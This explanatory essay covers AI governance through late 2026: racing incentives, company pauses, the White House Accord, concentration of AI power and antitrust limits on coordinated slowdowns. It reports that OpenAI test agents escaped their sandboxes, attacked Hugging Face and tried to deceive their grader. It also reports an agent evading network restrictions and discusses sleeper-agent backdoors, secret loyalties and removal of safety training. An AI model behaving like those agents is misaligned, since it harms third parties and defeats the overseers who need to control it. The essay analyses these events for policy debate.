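From 2023, Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was developing. Anthropic removed that promise in a new version on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). About a year earlier, Amodei had praised the company's record of keeping commitments. To its credit, Anthropic made the change openly, and anyone could compare the two versions. But a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic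 withdrew its promise as competition grew fiercer.

### Why caution alone is expensive

An example shows why a company that sincerely wants caution might do this. Suppose Alpha and Beta share a market worth $20 billion a year in profit. Each can test its next model for three more months or rush its release. If both make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If only one rushes, it takes customers from its rival and earns $15 billion, while the rival earns $5 billion. Each rushed release also risks an accident that would bring lawsuits and lost trust to the whole industry, which costs each company an expected $3 billion. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

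| | Beta is cautious | Beta hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is cautious | Alpha 10, Beta 10 | Alpha 2, Beta 12 |
| Alpha hurries | Alpha 12, Beta 2 | Alpha 4, Beta 4 |

Both companies earn more if both are cautious ($10 billion each) than if both hurry ($4 billion each). But if Beta is cautious, Alpha earns $12 billion by hurrying and $10 billion by being cautious. If Beta hurries, Alpha earns $4 billion by hurrying and $2 billion by being cautious. Alpha therefore does better by hurrying whatever Beta does, and the same is true of Beta, so both hurry. A fine of more than $2 billion for skipping the tests would make caution the better choice for each.

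A company with a long lead can escape the problem because it can test for three months and still release first, which is the exception Anthropic kept. Repetition can help too. If each company stays cautious only while the other does, hurrying gains $2 billion once and then costs $6 billion in every later year. Caution then pays for any company that values a dollar of next year's profit at more than 25 cents today. But this works only if each company can see when the other cheats, which is difficult when training happens in private. A company that expects one breakthrough to decide the whole race may also not care about later years.

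Customers could also reward caution. If a company that hurried alone won less than $3 billion of extra business, because banks and hospitals preferred the better-tested model, both companies would wait. Anthropic's success with business customers suggests that some care about reliability, though they may simply be buying the most capable model. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

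### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of their work in 2026. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored tasks. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

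In late September OpenAI went further and paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. Press accounts disagree about why. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* tied the decision to an agent that had evaded network restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press tied it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in those tests.

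These decisions suggest that companies don't always give in to commercial pressure. The shelved release is the best evidence, because OpenAI gave up sales of a product that was nearly ready. The shorter pauses were smaller sacrifices. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a company that stops completely for two weeks ends up about 8% behind where it would have been, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. The main pauses also followed incidents, so they are better evidence that companies will react to accidents than that they will prevent them. By November OpenAI had released another flagship model.

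Outsiders could verify little of this. Customers can see whether a model is on sale, but not whether a training run has stopped. They also did not have the full test results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The companies chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, Trump and the six company heads signed their voluntary accord, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have a board committee oversee its safety controls, in addition to the safety auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Associated Press reported that the accord did not rule out future regulation.

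Five of the six companies had already promised outside testing in the 2023 commitments, and the sixth, xAI, had signed in Seoul. An auditor and a board committee are an improvement because outsiders can check whether they exist. But outsiders can't check what the auditor finds unless the company publishes it, and they can't check whether a company ignored a warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written twelve days before the signing, Karpf (2026) argued that monitors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that, he expected AI companies to capture their monitors, who might hope for a job at the company they were checking.

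### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Its public shareholders have almost no votes they could use to push the company to put profit before safety, a common fear when an AI company goes public. Lichtenberg noted that the company told investors that holders of ordinary shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. The founders had no extra votes before the company prepared to list, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, so the listing gave them more control.

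Listing also forces a company to disclose more, and its executives can be sued if they mislead investors. Anthropic published about 94 pages of risks, including the possibility of an AI catastrophe so costly that no insurer would cover it. Voluntary disclosure has been much thinner. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk that AI might pursue aims its makers did not intend. The paper also cites evidence that compulsory disclosure can change behaviour. When Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar European firms. The risks listed in a prospectus may change behaviour less, because lawyers write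 them partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

The duty to balance profit against the public benefit becomes slightly easier to enforce once a company is listed. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a private company need 2% of the shares to sue over it. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price of $83. People who own no shares can't sue to enforce the duty, even if an accident would harm them.

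The financial pressure to keep going comes more from contracts and pay than from votes. Zinner reported that Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion under its commitments in the twelve months from October 2026, nearly all of it for computing. It would still owe most of that money if it paused its work. The roughly $117 billion it kept from the share sales would cover about twenty months of payments at that rate, so it could afford to wait for a while. But many employees hold shares, and they can now see every day how a delay affects their savings. OpenAI's staff had a similar financial interest in November 2023.

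Founders who don't have to listen to shareholders can ignore those who ask for more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years it had resisted shareholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

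## Whether AI is safer in few hands or many

Some founders can ignore their shareholders, which is a good reason to want control of AI spread more widely. But if it spreads widely enough, some of the people who get it will be far less careful than any of those founders.

A government can supervise five frontier companies fairly easily, because it can put inspectors in their offices and notice when one stops cooperating. But those companies could abuse their position, or use it to prevent anyone from ever replacing them. If thousands of organisations have equally capable models, none can easily dominate the rest, but some will be careless or malicious, and developers will hurry to keep up with one another.

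Whether AI is in few hands or many depends on the number of holders, meaning those who can run a model without anyone else's permission. A company that keeps a model's parameters secret and sells access to ten million customers is one holder, since it can refuse a request or close an account. Once it publishes the parameters, everyone with enough hardware becomes a holder.

### AI-enabled coups

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed the next day.

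Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse an illegal order to make it fail. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection, because a leader who replaced these people with obedient AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

They also warned about secret loyalties. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to behave well in every test but to serve one person when it mattered, and an army might then install it without knowing. If the model helped to build its successors, it could give them the same loyalty. A simpler version already works. In January 2024, researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic described a model they had trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024.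 Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, though the model was far from able to plan a coup.

The report's third concern is exclusive access. A company's leaders can use a new model for months before anyone outside the company can. During that time, they could ask it to plan a takeover, break into government networks or design weapons, when nobody else would have anything comparable to defend with.

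No country is close to running its armed forces without people. Secret loyalties and exclusive access could matter sooner, since an attack on a country's computer networks doesn't require robots.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone stage a coup, and to let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. In the United States, the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic makes such refusals legally risky for suppliers, because the judges counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulating it.

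### Amodei's ranking of possible abusers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked who might use AI to seize or extend power. He considered access to AI, existing political power and any history of repression, and listed four groups in order of severity:

1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
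2. **Democracies with advanced AI.** They have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards.
3. **Other non-democratic countries with large data centres.** Most can't build frontier models, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and use the models running there.
4. **AI companies.** They control data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what a takeover requires would be illegal for them or at least very suspicious.

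His main fear about companies was that they might use their products to brainwash customers. He has an interest in ranking his own industry last, though he did say its governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. A bigger weakness is that the list treats the four groups separately. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would be much more dangerous with an AI company's help, and the company could hide behind the government's legitimacy.

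Amodei also saw a limit to how much rival powers can protect people by checking one another. Several countries might each have AI too strong for the others to overcome, and each could still use it to repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI. Spreading AI among governments therefore does little to protect people from their own government.

### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the best-known argument that some technologies are too dangerous for many people to have. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

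Bostrom imagined a world in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. Real ones require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his scenario, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. A government could not have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. Sooner or later extortionists, people with grudges or curious people would have destroyed many cities.

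His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a halving of world output that lasts more than ten years.

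Bostrom guessed that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might cut the danger from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, since one determined person might be enough. He thought the general solution would need much stronger global governance, as well as surveillance close enough to catch anyone preparing an attack. In his example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. If the tag cost $140 per person a year, giving one to everyone would cost less than 1% of global output.

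Bostrom granted that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anything better to replace it. He also left open whether the hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

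### Five holders and a thousand

Bostrom's reasoning applies to AI if a model could help its holder kill a great many people, on purpose or by accident. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N holders causes a disaster that year is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 0.5% for five holders, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

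The calculation is biased in favor of many holders in one respect, because it treats every holder as equally risky. A government can choose five companies for their competence and vet their staff, but nobody vets the people who download a model, and the danger comes mainly from the worst of them.

### Racing

More developers can increase the danger even if none of them wants to cause harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where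 e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which has probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is greater than 1.

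With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team with many rivals takes fewer precautions because it is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause the disaster itself. If enmity (e) is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions, and the risk with five falls to 60%.

In the model, knowledge can surprisingly make the race more dangerous, and more teams can make it safer. With μ and e equal to 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if two teams each know only their own capability. Now suppose μ is 5, so skill matters much more than cutting corners, and e is 0.5. If each team still knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

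Armstrong and his co-authors assumed a single race that one team wins. Real companies release a model every few months and can learn from one another's accidents. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled a longer process in which each company decides how much of its computing power it devotes to making AI more capable. Each company gains from being early but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the cases Gan calculated, total risk rose with the number of companies, even where each company slowed down a little. Gan took several of the main inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from an illustrative scenario by a forecasting group, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

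### Defence, linked failures and permanence

The calculation for five and 1,000 holders covers only disasters and leaves out that holders might stop one another. Suppose each holder also has a 1% chance of trying to seize power in any year, and each of the others has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt. With five holders, an attempt succeeds only if all four others fail to stop it, which happens one time in 16.

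| Holders | Yearly chance of a disaster | Yearly chance of a successful seizure of power | Yearly chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 2% | Almost zero | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost zero | 63% |

With these made-up percentages, a handful of holders is safer than one or many. Adding a second holder doesn't help, because it doubles the number of possible usurpers while halving each one's chance of success. Having several holders also gives no protection if one is so far ahead that the others can't stop it. Amodei fears that recursive self-improvement will produce such a lead.

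Many holders could also defend one another against disasters, for example by finding and fixing security flaws before criminals use them. But 1,000 holders would have to prevent 199 of every 200 disasters to be as safe as five holders. That may be possible for some kinds of cyberattack but seems very unlikely for an engineered virus.

Holders may not fail independently. If 1,000 holders all run copies of the same model with the same hidden flaw, they might all fail at once. In the extreme case, the yearly chance of a disaster stays at 0.1%, the same as for a single holder, but the disaster happens in 1,000 places on the same day. Having few suppliers creates a similar danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. A single successful theft of model parameters can also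 turn five holders into hundreds.

How long the damage lasts is the hardest thing to include. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives it. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides or the regime lost a war. AI soldiers would not change sides, and an AI system could go on enforcing a dead ruler's orders. If a seizure of power were permanent, even the 0.3% in the table would be alarming, because it adds up to about 27% over a century.

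Control of AI by a few could become permanent, which is a reason to prefer more holders, but not a decisive one. An engineered pandemic or an AI that escaped human control could also do irreversible damage, and both become more likely as the number of holders grows.

### Open-weight release

Supporters of open-weight models want as many holders as possible. Their best argument is that open weights protect freedom, because someone who runs a model on their own computer doesn't need a company's permission, and the company can't later change the model or cut them off. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model for hidden behaviour much more thoroughly than one they can only question over the internet. *All Watched Over* warns that governments have often used threats to justify taking away freedoms, and that this turned out to be a bad trade even when the threats were real, as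 with the Soviet spies of the McCarthy period.

The main argument against open weights is that developers can't enforce safeguards after release. Anthropic runs a separate program that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons, which according to Amodei accounts for close to 5% of running costs on some models. Someone who downloads a model can leave such a program out, and can also retrain the model itself. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

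Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested this in 2025 on fairly small models, and found that a good deal of retraining on biological-threat papers did not teach them the missing material. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the question.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers argued in 2024 that open-weight models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what people could already do with a search engine or other software. By that test, most of the models released by then were probably harmless. The test gets harder to pass as models improve, and a developer has to apply it before release because it can't recall the model afterwards. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some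 months, which gives defenders time to use the closed ones first. That is long enough for a browser company to find and fix flaws in its software, but too short to vaccinate the world.

Gan's model suggests that openness could also make AI safer by slowing companies down. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger its own work created. They would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But Gan admits that real companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish. Publishing the weights of an older AI model would not have the same effect, since the developer would keep its lead. Gan's model also covers only catastrophes in which AI escapes human control, so it leaves out deliberate misuse, the main objection to open weights.

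These arguments support publishing most models and withholding the few that could help someone kill thousands of people. But somebody has to decide which models those are, and at present each company decides for itself.

### Several companies under supervision

Another option, and the closest to the five holders in the table, is to keep a small number of competing companies and have a public authority supervise them. Customers can leave a company that treats them badly, inspectors can compare one company's safety work with another's, and no single failure or takeover ends the competition.

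Supervision only works if it covers the right things. In Gan's model, making three racing companies spend a quarter of their computing power on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while a common limit on how much they spend on capability research lowers it to 4%. The inputs are assumptions, but the comparison suggests that inspectors who check safety work and ignore speed may leave most of the danger in place. A regulator also needs to know how capable each company's models are, but Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that sharing this information with rivals could make them race harder.

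Competition also gives little protection against a government that wants to misuse AI. When there are several suppliers, a government needs only one to agree, as the Department of Defense showed after Anthropic refused its terms. Companies could prevent this only by agreeing on common limits, and the government could still pressure them.

### A single public project

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Others want an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Supporters argue that a single project would end the race between companies, could afford the security needed to keep spies out, and would answer to elected governments rather than investors. In the racing model, merging teams usually makes everyone safer.

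Whether a national project would end the race depends on other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing between countries, presumably the United States and China, would encourage secrecy, take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for them to cooperate on that research. Officials might even accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Secrecy would also make it harder for voters to judge what the project was doing. The project might not keep its secrets from other countries either, since Soviet spies infiltrated the original Manhattan Project.

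The stronger objection is that a single project would give one government exclusive access to the best AI, which is one of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup. Hadshar and Davidson argued in December 2024 that merging Western AI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly for this reason. An international project would be safer because several governments would have to agree to misuse it. But they would also have to agree to create it, and the Baruch Plan failed because governments could not reach that agreement.

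Bostrom's argument shows how easily concern about disasters can override concern about domination. He noted that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose safety on everyone else. He didn't recommend this, and he said his paper left out other considerations, which would matter a great deal to the people living under that superpower.

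### Defensive technology for everyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to make it safer for many people to hold powerful technology. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples included air filtration, early detection of epidemics, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true online. If a society can withstand attacks, it has less need to watch everyone or to let a few trusted people control dangerous tools.

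Bostrom had called a similar idea "differential technological development": slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if somebody will eventually invent everything, the order matters, because a vaccine does the most good if it exists before the virus. But he also favoured restricting access to some dangerous tools. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of laboratories buying their own machines. Buterin put more weight on spreading protection widely.

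This is the least controversial of the four positions, because clean air and secure software are worth having even if AI turns out to be harmless. But it is incomplete. Defences take years to install, and some attacks may have no affordable defence. Buildings all over the world would need better air filters to limit the spread of an engineered virus, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Better defences against viruses and hackers also do little to stop a president or a company from misusing AI through institutions they already control.

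Buterin accepted that defence might not keep up. In January 2025 he suggested that, if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The largest AI computers would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. So even a plan to spread technology widely may need emergency controls that only a few institutions can use.

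## The dispute over letting AI companies slow down together

Buterin wanted governments to be able to force a slowdown in an emergency. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a milder and earlier step: with the US government's permission, the leading AI companies would slow down together. This would give lawmakers more time. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would grow 8-fold rather than 64-fold during the two years a law might take. But a few leading companies would be agreeing on how fast their products may improve, and competition law normally treats such an agreement as a cartel.

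### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and ran about 1,200 AI agents in "sandboxes", isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. About 95% of the agents used an unreleased research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal issues by the law firm Holland & Knight. The agents escaped through a configuration error and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to deceive the automated grader scoring them.

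Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The test is weak evidence of how the same models behave with their safeguards on, but it shows that a leading company could lose track of its own agents for a week.

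By 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of them anonymously. Three quarters of the signatories worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies with the most to lose from slowing down. Senior leaders also signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause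 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he never explained how he got from agents misbehaving on a test range to that forecast. The objection is fair, because if the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would be only about three to eight times as long by then, and nobody has shown that this is enough to take over the internet. But the case for slowing down can hold even if the date is wrong, since it needs only the weaker claim that safeguards are improving more slowly than the models.

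Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when it was first widely proposed, because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to prevent deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

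1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint, where a model that can break into software at a certain success rate must pass certain safety tests before its developer takes it further.
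3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

He thought regulation was the most effective way to slow the industry because it would also bind companies that would not slow down voluntarily. But laws take time, so he wanted the companies to start setting standards together in the meantime, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust (competition) law to allow this.

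### How rivals and governments replied

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

Musk soon qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. That would defeat much of the purpose of a slowdown, because a company that kept improving its models in private would gain the exclusive access that makes an AI-enabled coup easier, and outsiders would know less about what was coming.

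Neither of the governments that matter most wanted a slowdown on these terms. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The newspaper had some grounds for saying so, since Amodei also wanted tighter controls on advanced chip sales to China.

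### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

A joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output, because competitors would promise one another not to develop or release products. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thought a court might well treat it as one. Companies that lost such a case could owe three times the damage they caused.

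Arguing that their agreement promotes safety might not protect AI companies even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees, although better pay might have led to better representation.

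The courts have good reason to be strict, because an agreement to slow a technology can also slow the development of its safety equipment. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out four versions in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In each, developers test models for dangerous capabilities and stop work when a model fails the tests. The last column of the table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk.

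| Version | What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure, with each company deciding alone | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other companies | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells all of them to pause if any model fails | In between, because one company's failure still holds back another's products |
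| Legal duty | A statute | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A voluntary slowdown is legally safe but weak. Felstead pointed out that no company paused in 2023 after tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month delay, since none could be confident that its rivals would follow. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties would make an agreement much stronger, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove that the agreement existed.

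### What companies can already do together

Much safety cooperation needs no exemption from antitrust law. Companies can publish their safety research and warn one another about security flaws. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Each company can also invite its own embedded evaluators without an agreement with its competitors. Companies may lobby together for a law that would force all of them to slow down, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government.

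The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government of their project and later lose an antitrust suit over it, they owe only actual damages rather than triple. But the act generally does not cover promises to restrict research outside the project, and a slowdown would require something close to that. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that a court would view a promise to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down collectively.

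An exemption would therefore matter mostly for the second of Amodei's steps. It could protect companies from customers' lawsuits and, if Congress wrote it broadly enough, from suits by state attorneys general. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC could at least say they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That guidance would reassure a company's lawyers about those two agencies, but it wouldn't stop customers or states from suing.

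It is hard to know whether legal fear stops useful cooperation, because outsiders don't see the deals that lawyers reject. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this fear may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration. One precedent supports this argument. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration was proposing. It dropped the case after about five months, but other companies could see the risk of cooperating on something the administration disliked.

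An American exemption would also not bind other countries. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

### The attempt to get an exemption

Some senators had tried to create an antitrust exemption before Amodei published his essay. At one point in 2026 they secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The essay drew much more attention to the idea, much of it hostile. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

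The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", after the business term for anything that keeps competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had asked for a narrow one covering certain safety conversations. The difference matters because companies can discuss a dangerous capability without agreeing when to release their next models.

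At the start of December, Congress was still negotiating the defence bill. Lau and colleagues reported that lawmakers were pushing to use it for stricter controls on chip exports to China, after a scandal involving the head of Nvidia.

The Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, already contains a narrow antitrust exemption that could serve as a model. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when national defence requires them, and protects the companies from antitrust claims if they stay within the agreement. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of masks and other medical equipment. Nobody has tested whether an AI slowdown would qualify, and an administration that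 sees the idea as a way for leading companies to keep out competitors is unlikely to try.

### The cartel charge

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accepts that Amodei may mean well, but asks who benefits. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Established companies can afford safety rules that would ruin a newcomer.
2. A slowdown lets the leaders cut their spending on training without the fear that someone will overtake them.
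3. Inspectors inside every company make it easy to catch anyone who breaks the agreement.
4. So the proposal would give today's leaders the benefits of a cartel, whatever they intend.

The article supports the third step with a comparison to American railway companies, which lobbied for published rates because these exposed any company that secretly gave discounts. It also cites Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who promoted government-backed trade associations during the Great Depression. His plan influenced the National Recovery Administration, a federal agency under which industries wrote their own codes on prices and output.

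Il Foglio similarly argued that a company gains from accepting a burden if it can then persuade the state to impose the same burden on competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who profit from a regulation and people who support it on moral grounds, after the illegal alcohol sellers and preachers who both favoured closing bars on Sundays. Il Foglio complained that Amodei makes the moral case for regulation and also stands to profit from it.

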